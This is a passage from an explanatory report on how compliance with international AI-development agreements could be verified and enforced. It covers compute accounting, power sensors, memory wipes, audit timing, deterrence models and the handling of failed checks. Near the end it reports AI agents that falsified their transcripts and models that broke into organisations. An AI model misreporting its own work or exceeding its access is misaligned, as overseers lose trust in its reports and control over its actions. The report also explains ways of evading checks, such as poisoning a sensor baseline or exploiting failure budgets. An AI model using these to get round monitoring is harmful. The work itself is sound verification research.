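Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a new gigawatt site could be faster still. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site just below that size would need most of a year to reach the limit, which gives intelligence agencies and whistleblowers some time to expose it.

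The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk and counts algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for verification. If a new method trained an equally capable model with half the operations, the time to reach that capability would halve in every cell of the table. The verifier would then have to lower the limit and check sooner.

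### Accounting for every chip-hour

An operator planning a forbidden run would probably take a small share of a cluster's chips, or a little time from all of them, because using the whole cluster would stop the permitted work. Compute accounting limits how much it can take. Scher and Thiergart describe three steps: the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left for a violation.

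A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 seconds) = about 69 million chip-hours

If the verifier confirms 95% of the month's work, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is only about 5% of what the run needs. But the operator can save its unfinished model and continue the next month. At the same rate, it would reach the limit after a little more than 19 months without leaving more than 5% of any month's work unexplained. With a million chips, it would need less than two months.

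The verifier should therefore keep a running total of unexplained time across all of an operator's sites, instead of starting from zero each month. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could combine a little unexplained work in declared data centres with more in undeclared ones.

A verifier can confirm that a job took place without knowing how long it should have taken. An operator might report ten hours for a job that needed eight and use the other two for something else. Baker and colleagues propose estimating how efficiently each job could run and comparing the total with measurements such as the chips' power use. They list both the estimates and the sensors as unsolved research problems. If the measurements are accurate only to within 5%, checking more records won't explain that 5%.

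A complementary approach is to make scattered chip-hours harder to combine. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones outside. Text answers are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but standard training constantly exchanges much more data. The restriction would slow a distributed training run and so lengthen the response window, although better methods for training over slow connections would reduce this benefit.

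Sensors could also reveal a hidden run while it is still under way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) placed a sensor on the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. A program learned the normal pattern of the current during permitted work, which was inference and idle time, and flagged anything else. Kimpson then hid bursts of training, from 5 to 240 seconds long, among normal inference. The system detected all 188 bursts that counted in the test, typically 3 seconds after training began.

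The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test also used a very small model and an operator that did not adapt its methods to the detector.

The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. Kimpson showed that an operator could run some training while the verifier was recording, so that the system would treat training as normal. Adding just 90 seconds of training to the data that set the alarm threshold made one hidden run undetectable. The system raised no extra alarms, so the verifier would not have known that anything was wrong.

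### Clearing the memory between checks

A hidden training run has to carry its unfinished model from one day to the next. If the verifier could make the operator erase everything in the chips' memory and prove it, the run would have to start again. The engineering company Amodo Design tested this idea in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*. The method has three steps:

1. The verifier sends a random starting value.
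2. The operator's machine uses it to calculate enough new values to fill the memory, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen places and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

A machine that kept secret data would not have room for all the new values. It could try to recalculate the missing ones when asked, but each value is a hash that depends on many earlier ones. Under this design, replacing a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, and the processor in the test could calculate about 40,900 in a millisecond.

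This protection takes a lot of computation. Amodo Design's first approach needed roughly 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold, and would have taken 61 hours to fill about 130 gigabytes. Dividing the memory into smaller parts made the process much faster. From tests on H200 hardware, the company estimates that clearing a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks. It corrected an earlier version of these results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

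Disks are much slower. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes, because its speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. Filling the 15 terabytes of disks in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

| What the operator clears | Time per clearing | Share of working time lost if daily | Share lost if monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory only | 43 minutes | 3% | 0.1% |
| Working memory and disks | about 24 hours | all of it | 3.3% |

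Daily clearing is therefore practical only if the disks are kept elsewhere, behind a connection that the verifier monitors. It would then restrict a hidden run on all 100,000 chips to about one day's work, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations (3.5% of the limit). Monthly clearing would be too infrequent for this cluster, because the full run takes only 29 days.

The operator must clear all the machines at the same time, or it could move the unfinished model from one to another. The verifier must also check what the operator loads afterwards, since the operator could hide the model among the permitted ones. Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to clear network switches and other devices with their own memory.

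Some memory has to remain for the operating system and drivers. The company aims for less than one gigabyte per system. At four chips to a tray, 100,000 chips fill 25,000 trays, and one gigabyte in each adds up to 25 terabytes, enough for 25 copies of a one-terabyte model. The verifier would therefore also have to confirm that this remaining memory held only the agreed software.

### Audit intervals and backlogs

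A verifier that audits monthly may take longer than a month to find a violation, because each audit can miss it. If each audit has a chance q of catching the violation, the sampling formula gives a probability of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ that at least one of n audits catches it. When q is 50%, this probability is 93.8% after four months and 96.9% after five, so the verifier needs five months to reach 95%.

| Chance that one audit catches the violation | Audits needed for 95% | Time with monthly audits | Time with weekly audits |
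|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 5 | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 20% | 14 | 14 months | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 29 | 29 months | 29 weeks |

A forbidden run on half of the 100,000 chips takes 58 days. If it starts just after an audit, the next audits come on days 30 and 60, so only the first can stop it, and the chance of catching it in time is 50%. A run on a tenth of the chips takes 289 days. Nine audits take place in that time, and the chance of catching it rises to 99.8%, with 19 days left to respond after the ninth.

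The formula assumes that the audits are independent. If the operator has found a trick that the test can't detect, repeating the same test won't expose it. Changing the test between audits, or sending different inspectors, makes repeated failure less likely.

A backlog can lengthen the delay even when the audit schedule stays the same. Suppose the verifier selects 11,000 records a day but can re-run only 10,000. The queue grows by 1,000 a day, and if the verifier checks the oldest records first, a new record waits nine days after three months and more than 36 days after a year. Breakdowns also create backlogs. After a ten-day outage, a cluster with 10% spare capacity needs another 100 days to catch up.

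Queues also form when there is enough capacity on average. If suspicious cases arrive at random and some take much longer to investigate than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to completion:

average time = 1 ÷ (cases the team can finish per month − cases that arrive per month)

If a team can finish ten cases a month and five arrive each month, a case takes about six days, including waiting. If nine arrive, it takes a month, and if 9.5 arrive, it takes two. False alarms join the same queue, so a real violation could wait for weeks even if a sensor detects the training within seconds.

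The verifier can check the most dangerous records first, but the others then wait longer. It helps to set a maximum age for unchecked records and to treat anything older as a failure of the system. A system can meet a target such as "10,000 checks a day" while its queue of unchecked records keeps growing.

### A response window that shrinks

For an agreement between rival states, the time it takes to finish a forbidden run may matter less than the time a cheating country needs to overtake its rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause the development of more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader can respond by restarting its own, but it must do so before the follower catches up. The response window is therefore the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

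In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. At first, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

The pause freezes both countries' AI capabilities but not their supply of chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, each country's research capacity doubles every 12 months. The later a country breaks the agreement, the faster it can make the same progress.

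| When the secret development begins | Follower in the main example | Follower with as much computing power as the leader |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months | 2.37 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months | 1.22 months |

The right-hand column leaves out diffusion, which makes it possible to follow the calculation. The follower has to repeat the research that the leader did in the six months before the pause. If capacity doubles every 12 months, this comes to 1 − 2^(−6/12), or 0.293 units of research. A follower that begins d months into the pause completes 2^(d/12) × (2^(T/12) − 1) units in T months. Setting the two equal gives its catch-up time:

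T = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12))

For d = 0 the result is 4.4 months, and for d = 24 it is 1.22.

For two countries with equal capabilities, Gan instead asks how long a secret programme would need to gain a decisive lead, since there is no gap to close. If that lead equals the progress a country would make in the first 12 months of full-speed development, the window again starts at 12 months, then falls to 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 months after two years.

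A fixed deadline for detection can therefore become too late as the agreement goes on. Gan gives the example of a verifier detecting a breach after ten months. This is soon enough at the start of the pause, but if a follower begins its breach a year later, it will have overtaken the leader by the time it is detected. The same happens with the monthly audits above. They need five months to reach 95%, or seven if the investigation and the restart take a month each. Seven months fits within the window at the start and after one year, but not after two.

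The starting value of 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The model calculates how the catch-up time declines from there. The decline hardly changes if AI development in general is slower. When Gan doubled the time that full-speed development takes, the catch-up time after two years was 5.80 months instead of 5.74. The decline depends much more on the growth of computing power, so its main cause would disappear if an agreement also stopped countries from adding chips.

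Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the main example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the paused leader. Yet the leader still reaches the final stage of the model first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The window then matters only if the follower can do something valuable with a temporary lead. Gan uses the same windows, along with what each side stands to gain, to calculate how much monitoring would deter cheating.

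### Comparison with nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets its detection goals in a similar way. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into a bomb component, and its inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a corresponding period.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
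|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for oxides and similar compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For AI, it would be useful to set shorter deadlines for things that are closer to dangerous use. A finished model that an operator can run immediately needs the shortest deadline, as separated plutonium does. An unfinished model allows more time, and idle chips allow the most. A practical deadline can still be longer than the strict test allows. The IAEA's goal is to detect the loss of plutonium metal within a month, although a state could convert the metal in much less time.

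Nuclear material is easier to account for in that a later measurement can reveal a loss, such as a state's removal of eight kilograms of plutonium from a store. When someone steals a model, the original stays on the operator's disks. After a forbidden training run, every chip is still in its rack, so counting the chips can't reveal the run, and the verifier depends on records of how the operator used them.

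The IAEA's deadlines also cover only detection. Baker and colleagues note that the agency refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. An AI agreement that copied the one-month goal would have to leave time within the response window for states to act after detection.

Conversion times for nuclear material depend on chemistry and metalworking, which change slowly, so the IAEA can keep the same goals for decades. The equivalent times for AI depend on how many chips an operator has and how efficiently it can train a model. A one-month deadline gives the verifier a chance to stop a run that uses half of a 100,000-chip cluster. If the operator expands to a million chips, a run that uses half of them reaches the limit in less than six days.

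## Whether checking later deters cheating

Even a check that comes too late to stop a violation can deter an operator from cheating if the operator expects to be caught. The check can come months later, as long as the operator believes it will happen and cares about the consequences.

### The covert adversary

Aumann and Lindell (2010) formalized this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* by defining a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to get caught. Cryptographers had mostly designed for either semi-honest parties, which follow the rules but try to learn secrets from the messages they receive, or malicious parties, which will do anything. Protecting against malicious parties takes much more computation than protecting against semi-honest ones. Covert adversaries fall between the two, and Aumann and Lindell consider them realistic in business, politics and diplomacy,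 where getting caught damages a reputation.

A system's deterrence factor is the minimum probability that the honest parties will notice an attempt to cheat. In one of Aumann and Lindell's designs, one party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation. The other party picks one copy at random to use and opens the rest to check them. The design also splits each input into random pieces to block a different attack. With ten copies and ten pieces, the deterrence factor is about 0.9. Using three of each takes much less work but lowers the factor to 0.5.

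The definition allows some cheating to succeed. In a weaker version, a cheater learns the other side's secrets even if it gets caught, while in a stronger version, a cheater that gets caught learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Most checks of AI logs resemble the weaker version, since an operator that has trained a forbidden model still has the model when the verifier finds out. Keeping a new model encrypted until the verifier releases the key comes closer to the stronger version.

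Sealed records make cheating harder for a covert adversary, who has to keep every past act hidden. By the sampling formula, a secret project whose jobs each carry a 1% risk of exposure has a 95% chance of being exposed after 300 jobs. The risk also grows with time. If the verifier rechecks old records every year with better tools, and each recheck has a 10% chance of recognising an old trick, the chance of exposure over ten years is 65%.

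The threat of a later check deters cheating only while the evidence exists. Once the operator is allowed to delete the original data, the verifier may be left with only a hash, from which it cannot tell whether the work was forbidden. A long retention period therefore deters cheating even if the verifier rarely looks at the oldest records.

### How long a penalty can wait

Suppose cheating gains the operator g a month and continues for D months, until the verifier has checked the records and somebody has stopped the violation. The operator keeps the gain, but with probability q it pays a penalty L. Cheating does not pay if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

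qL ≥ gD, so D ≤ qL ÷ g

If cheating gains €10 million a month, the probability of a penalty is 50% and the penalty is €100 million, the longest delay that still deters is:

0.5 × 100 ÷ 10 = 5 months

The same limit applies if the operator plans to cheat until the verifier catches it. With a check every D months, the operator can expect to last 1/q rounds and gain gD in each, so the penalty has to be at least gD/q. The effect of the delay therefore depends on the ratio D/q. A monthly check that catches a fifth of violations deters as well as a check every five months that catches all of them.

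A violation leads to a penalty with probability q, which falls if the sample misses the false records, the test fails to recognise them, or the operator can blame a malfunction. Mistaken penalties also weaken deterrence, because honest operators risk them too. If honest operators have a 10% chance of a wrongful penalty, cheating raises the risk of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, and the limit falls from five months to four.

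If an operator that gets caught has to give up everything it gained as well as paying the penalty, the limit rises to qL ÷ ((1 − q)g), or ten months in the example. Money is easier to take away than a trained model, which the operator may have copied.

A penalty in the distant future may also worry the operator less than one next week. If it discounts future gains and losses at a rate r per month, the limit becomes:

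D ≤ (1/r) × ln(1 + r × qL/g)

| Monthly discount rate | Longest delay that deters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 months |
| 1% | 4.9 months |
| 10% | 4.1 months |
| 20% | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 2.5 months |

Discounting makes little difference to a company that plans years ahead, but it matters more for individuals. A manager who expects to leave soon and be beyond punishment afterwards behaves like someone with a high discount rate, even if the company is patient. An internal audit a year later may therefore deter the company but not the manager who falsifies an approval.

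The calculation changes completely if success lets the cheater escape the penalty. A state that gains a decisive military advantage from a secret AI project may no longer fear sanctions. A finding then counts only if it comes within the response window, and a larger fine for late discoveries achieves nothing. Let V be what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with staying honest, and L what it loses if it gets caught in time. Cheating does not pay if:

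chance of timely detection ≥ V ÷ (V + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the verifier needs a 50% chance of catching the violation in time. If the gain is nine times the loss, it needs 90%.

### Gan's agreement game

Gan analyses this case for two countries that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. Each can keep the agreement or secretly advance. In the main example, the payoffs are the same for both:

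| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The country advances while its rival pauses and never responds | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| The country pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These numbers combine the risk of an AI catastrophe, the cost of development and the value of controlling advanced AI. When both countries pause, each has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 3 and has costs of 0.2, which gives 2.5. When both race, the chance falls to 60% and the costs rise to 0.8, which gives 1.0.

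Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and receive a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause. With monitoring, a country that advances secretly may get caught in time. Its rival then restarts development, and both receive 1.0.

A secret advance therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 − 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it fails (2.5 − 1.0). The formula above gives the necessary chance of timely detection:

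0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) = 32%

Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, a 32% chance of a finding requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

The countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring, which costs each of them 27 × m in the example. The joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than the race, so neither will pay more than that:

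m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = about 0.056 findings a month

Cooperation is possible when the minimum rate for deterrence is below this maximum. That is true at the start, but the minimum rises as computing power grows and the window shrinks. It passes the maximum after 18.9 months, when the window is down to 6.89 months. After two years, deterrence would take 0.067 findings a month, a rate neither country would accept.

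A slow response also uses up some of the window. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. Halving the cost of monitoring lets cooperation last longer, until month 31.8, but at twice the original cost it can't begin. Even at the original cost, it can't begin if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the window then starts at only 4.4 months.

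Getting caught is a penalty only if the rival then restarts. In the main example it would, because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also considers a scenario where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather fall behind than race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The countries can sustain the necessary monitoring until month 10.4.

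Gan leaves out punishment after a successful breakout, which may make the model too pessimistic. If later sanctions reduced the payoff of success from 3.2 to 2.8, a 17% chance of timely detection would be enough to deter a breakout. In other ways the model favors the verifier, since it assumes that every finding is true and that both sides accept it. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The useful result is the method, which compares the monitoring needed to deter a breakout with the monitoring both sides would choose.

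### Deterrence and assurance

With a 32% chance of timely detection, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. Deterrence requires only that the attempt be a bad bet for the cheater. The other country may want assurance, meaning confidence that an attempt would fail. Holding the chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window would take:

ln(10) ÷ 12 = about 0.19 findings a month

| Aim | Chance of timely detection | Findings per month | Cost to each country |
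|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 32% | 0.032 | 0.9 |
| The most both would pay for | 49% | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| Success held to 10% | 90% | 0.19 | 5.2 |

Assurance at this level would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Monitoring would have to become about 71% cheaper, or the window would have to grow to 41 months, which is longer than the 36-month pause.

The gap matters because one country can easily misjudge what the other wants. Suppose the follower values an unanswered breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2. Deterring it would then take a 50% chance of timely detection, slightly more than both countries would pay for. If the leader relied on the 32% figure, the follower would cheat and probably succeed. Assurance depends only on how well the monitoring works, not on guesses about the follower's motives.

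A company that audits its own staff can usually rely on deterrence alone, because its penalties are large compared with what an employee gains from a false record and it can survive occasional fraud. A state that could permanently lose its security has good reason to want assurance, though it may not be able to get enough.

### Inspection games and the timing of checks

Both calculations assume a chance of detection, but that chance depends partly on whether the operator can predict the checks. Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector who cannot check everything and an operator who decides whether and when to cheat. Gan cites a research tradition that uses these models to study guaranteed detection, timeliness and deterrence.

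If the inspector always checks, the operator never cheats, and the checks begin to look like a waste of money. If the inspector then stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Unless the inspector firmly commits to a rate of checking, the two sides tend towards occasional checks and occasional cheating. The inspector can do better by publicly committing to check slightly more often than the rate at which cheating stops being worthwhile. It should announce how much it will check but not which records.

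*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to people who train AI models for payment, aiming to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. An earlier scheme checked the largest changes to the model, on the assumption that faked training would usually look most suspicious there, but other researchers designed forgeries that passed. Zhao and colleagues instead check random stages of the training and fix the random seeds in advance, so that a forger cannot exploit the tolerance for small differences.

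This scheme needs fewer checks if the person doing the training first puts down a deposit about as large as the payment. The number of stages to check then stays roughly constant however long the training is, whereas without a deposit it grows slowly with the length of the training. A deposit also means the verifier does not have to collect the penalty from someone who has disappeared. An AI company could put down a deposit with a regulator, but losing the money might matter little to a state that expects a strategic advantage.

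Choosing inspection dates at random can reduce how long an operator can expect a violation to go undetected. Suppose an inspector visits at the end of every year and once more during the year, and every visit is certain to reveal a violation in progress. If the extra visit always takes place at the end of June, an operator that starts violating at the beginning of January or July has six months before discovery. If the inspector instead picks the date at random, and the operator cannot tell whether the visit has already happened, the best rule is to visit t months into the year with probability density 1/(12 − t), and never after 7.6 months. The average time to discovery is then at most 12/e, or about 4.4 months, whenever the operator starts.

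The random date shortens the average delay but makes the longest delay longer. If a forbidden project takes just over six months, the fixed visit in June always catches it before it is finished. With the random date, an operator that starts shortly before the end of June has about a 68% chance that the extra visit has already happened, in which case it can finish before the December visit. Where detecting a violation late is useless, the rules should set a maximum interval between checks and add surprise checks.

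Sealed records reduce the need for surprise visits. A factory inspector sees only what is happening on the day of the visit, so an owner who knows the date can clean up beforehand. Sealed records cover every day since the last check, and the operator can't rewrite them after learning the date of the next one. The date can therefore be public, as long as the operator can't predict which records will be checked.

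### Audits after the work: Indonesian roads and Danish taxes

These models assume that people weigh gains against risks. The closest field test of a delayed audit is *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

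To measure theft independently, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and asked workers about their wages. The missing money was the difference between the road's cost estimated from this information and the cost in the village's accounts.

In villages without the announced audit, 27.7% of the road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken calculates the effect in several ways and puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, or roughly 30% of the level without the announced audit.

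The government auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction, mainly to show that the threat was real. They audited all the chosen villages about ten months after construction started, when the work was finished and the engineers had already taken their measurements. Olken found no significant difference between villages audited both during and after construction and those audited only afterwards. The expectation of an audit had therefore reduced the theft, without any correction by the auditors.

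Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared, even though an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but the problems were mostly missing receipts and irregular purchasing, which rarely prove theft. In the formula, the chance of a check was 100%, but q, the chance of a penalty, was much lower. Prosecutions were rare, and the main risks were public embarrassment and a lost election. Among village heads who faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%.

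Some of the cheating also changed form. Officials who expected an audit gave more project jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. An AI operator might similarly move forbidden work to a channel that isn't recorded.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) studied another part of the experiment, in which Olken had invited more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending. It found that the extra invitations considerably reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but not where an audit was also planned. If the same happened in a company, employees might report less misconduct because they assumed the auditors would find it.

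*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters warning of an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income that only they could declare, such as earnings from self-employment. Neither affected income that employers or banks had reported to the authority, where evasion was already close to zero.

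The Danish result supports the use of independent records. The threat of an audit adds little deterrence where such records make a false log entry easy to expose, and it matters most where the operator's own account is the only one.

Both experiments are good evidence for audits of companies and their employees, who operate under an authority that can punish them. They are much weaker evidence about rival states, because a state might use a forbidden AI system to escape its penalty, whereas a village head could not use the stolen money to escape the next election. The experiments also compared an expected audit with a small chance of one, so they do not show how the effect changes when the audit comes after two years instead of ten months.

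### Whether faster punishment deters more

Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed crime researchers, and 48% thought that swift punishment plays a major role in deterrence. Yet 35% knew of no evidence on its effect, and another 22% called the evidence scarce.

Dušek and Traxler tested the belief with speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. When the cameras started, missing approvals and a backlog delayed many tickets in a sample of 14,250, some by up to three months. The researchers later changed the software so that it randomly sent some of another 11,250 tickets within four days and most of the rest after two to four weeks. The cameras recorded every passing car, so they could see how drivers behaved afterwards.

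A ticket reduced the likelihood of speeding by 34–44%, and the effect lasted. The effect did not detectably differ between tickets that arrived within days and those that arrived after three months. But when a ticket went out four or more weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7–9%, perhaps because drivers thought a slow authority was less likely to enforce the fine.

Faster tickets still had a practical advantage, because drivers slowed down only after receiving one. A ticket that arrived three months earlier meant three more months of slower driving. Likewise, if an AI operator is violating a rule continuously, an earlier penalty would stop the violation sooner, even if the speed of the penalty has no psychological effect.

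The study measures how people react to a penalty they have received, but an agreement on AI depends more on what an operator decides before it has received one. The usual fine was only about $40, and a driver gains little from each extra day of speeding. The gains from a secret AI project can grow every month, so a delay that hardly matters for traffic fines could make the project worthwhile to the operator.

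Other research is inconclusive. A well-known programme in Hawaii that punished probation violations immediately had encouraging results, but it also changed the certainty and severity of punishment, and later trials elsewhere did not reproduce those results. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, by Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment that varied both when people learned whether they had been detected and when they were punished. Deterrence was stronger at very short and very long delays than at those in between. One possible reason is that a long wait without news is itself unpleasant.

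This evidence gives little reason to shorten a delay purely for its psychological effect. The good reasons to shorten it are that doing so reduces the gain from cheating, stops the violation sooner and leaves less time to escape the penalty. If no harm becomes permanent during the delay, checking more records slowly may well deter cheating better than checking a few quickly.

### Accidents, intruders and AI systems

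Deterrence works only on someone who makes a choice and has something to lose. When Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in 2026 because of a configuration error, nobody at the company had decided to break a rule. The threat of a penalty can encourage an operator to test its configurations more carefully, but it cannot prevent an error the operator doesn't know about.

An intruder who works anonymously from another country may never face a penalty. If so, L in the formula is zero, and the longest delay that still deters is also zero. Later checks can still show what the intruder took and help the operator fix the weakness that let the intruder in, but preventing the theft requires access controls and rapid detection.

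It is less clear whether later checks deter an AI system that acts against its operator's wishes. A fine can deter it only if it has goals that the fine would affect. The operator can shut the system down or retrain it after it misbehaves, but there is little reason to assume that this prospect would restrain it beforehand. Expecting a check may even lead a system to falsify its records, as with the agents in the Hugging Face incident that falsified parts of their transcripts.

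Penalizing the operator instead gives it a reason to supervise its agents and limit their access. This may reduce violations but does not deter the agents themselves, so irreversible actions still need approval or an automatic block beforehand.

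## What to do when a record fails the check

A later check deters cheating only if a failed check has consequences. But a mismatch between a sealed hash and a recalculated one doesn't prove that the operator cheated, because an honest operator's faulty chip can cause the same mismatch as a forged record.

### Five possible causes

| Cause | How it leads to a failure | Evidence that points to it |
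|---|---|---|
| Tampering | someone changed the record after sealing, or sealed a false one | outside records contradict it; failures cluster around certain customers or times |
| Software fault | the recorder garbled an entry, or the re-run used the wrong version | failures begin with an update and all look alike |
| Hardware error | a chip calculated a wrong value, or a bit changed in memory | the same machine makes errors on test computations |
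| Lost file | a disk or database broke down | unrelated files on the same disk are missing too |
| Verifier's mistake | the verifier's cluster had the wrong settings or a fault of its own | the record passes on a second, independent cluster |

An operator can imitate most of these signs. It could start forbidden work on the day of a software update, or run it on a machine with a known fault. The signs can therefore make one cause more likely than another, but they rarely establish the cause.

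Hardware errors are hardest to recognise when nothing crashes, as in silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six training interruptions from this cause in 54 days, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later training job at Meta on about 32,000 chips. Corrupted or invalid numbers interrupted it 37 times, and engineers traced all the cases to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights had jumped by more than 10 million.

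Meta's engineers now search for such servers by running a short training job with fixed data and methods, which should produce identical results on all healthy machines. A verifier could demand the same test for any machine behind a mismatch. A failure would support the operator's explanation, but a pass would prove little because some servers produce errors only occasionally.

An honest record can also fail because of settings on the verifier's computer. In an early run of Alimoğlu's experiment with a question-answering agent, the software picked up settings from the computer it was running on. Two honest answers to the same question came out 0.95 apart, well above the 0.608 that the final test allowed. Alimoğlu discarded the affected answers and fixed the agent's instructions before repeating the experiment.

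### One false alarm a day

Suppose a verifier re-runs 11,000 records a day, and one honest record in 10,000 fails for a technical reason:

11,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.1 false alarms a day, or about 400 a year

A failure rate of one in 10,000 is already a demanding standard. If each request runs on a single chip, 20 chips that always calculate wrongly are enough to produce that rate in a cluster of 200,000 chips.

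The verifier should take an alarm more seriously when false records are more common. The table assumes that the test catches every false record.

| Share of records that are false | Real findings per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.11 | 1.1 | 9% |

An operator that forges one record in 1,000 fails about 11 more checks a day than an honest one would, which is too many to put down to chance. If it forges one in 100,000, ten out of eleven alarms are false, but at 17 billion requests a day it is still forging 170,000 records daily.

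Repeating the check is the easiest way to remove some of the false alarms. If the verifier's own cluster made a random error, a second run on separate hardware will almost always pass. The chance of two such errors on the same record is one in 100 million, so at 11,000 checks a day it would happen about once in 25 years. But if the operator's chip made the error, every repeat will show the same mismatch, because the recorded answer is wrong.

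A verifier that readily accepts "hardware error" as an explanation gives every cheater an excuse. If half of the real violations it found were dismissed as malfunctions, the longest delay that still deters cheating would be halved.

Treating every mismatch as a violation would subject honest operators to about 400 accusations a year. A rule that halted the cluster on any day with an alarm would stop it about two days out of three. Operators might hide small faults that they would otherwise report, or leave the agreement. Between states, acting on a wrong conclusion can be disastrous, as when mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

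### Failure budgets and how to abuse them

The parties can agree in advance how many unexplained failures they will treat as normal. To set this limit, they would run the system for a test period, count the failures and find out what caused them. Up to that limit, the verifier handles each failure individually. A higher total triggers an investigation of the whole site.

At 1.1 false alarms a day, an honest operator averages 33 a month and would exceed a limit of 50 by chance only about once in 38 years. But an operator that forged 515,000 of its 17 billion records each day would add only about ten failures a month and would stay within that limit in seven months out of eight.

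The forgery is easier to detect over a year, when this operator would have about 516 failures and an honest one would have about 396, usually give or take 20. The budget should therefore include a yearly limit as well as a monthly one. An operator that stays within the budget should still have to explain individual failures. The verifier also has to watch how the parties set the budget, because the operator might use its least reliable machines in the test period to get a generous limit.

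Chips that stop working need a separate budget. From Meta's experience of training its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure for every 50,000 hours of chip time. For 200,000 chips, this gives:

200,000 × 24 ÷ 50,000 = 96 failures a day

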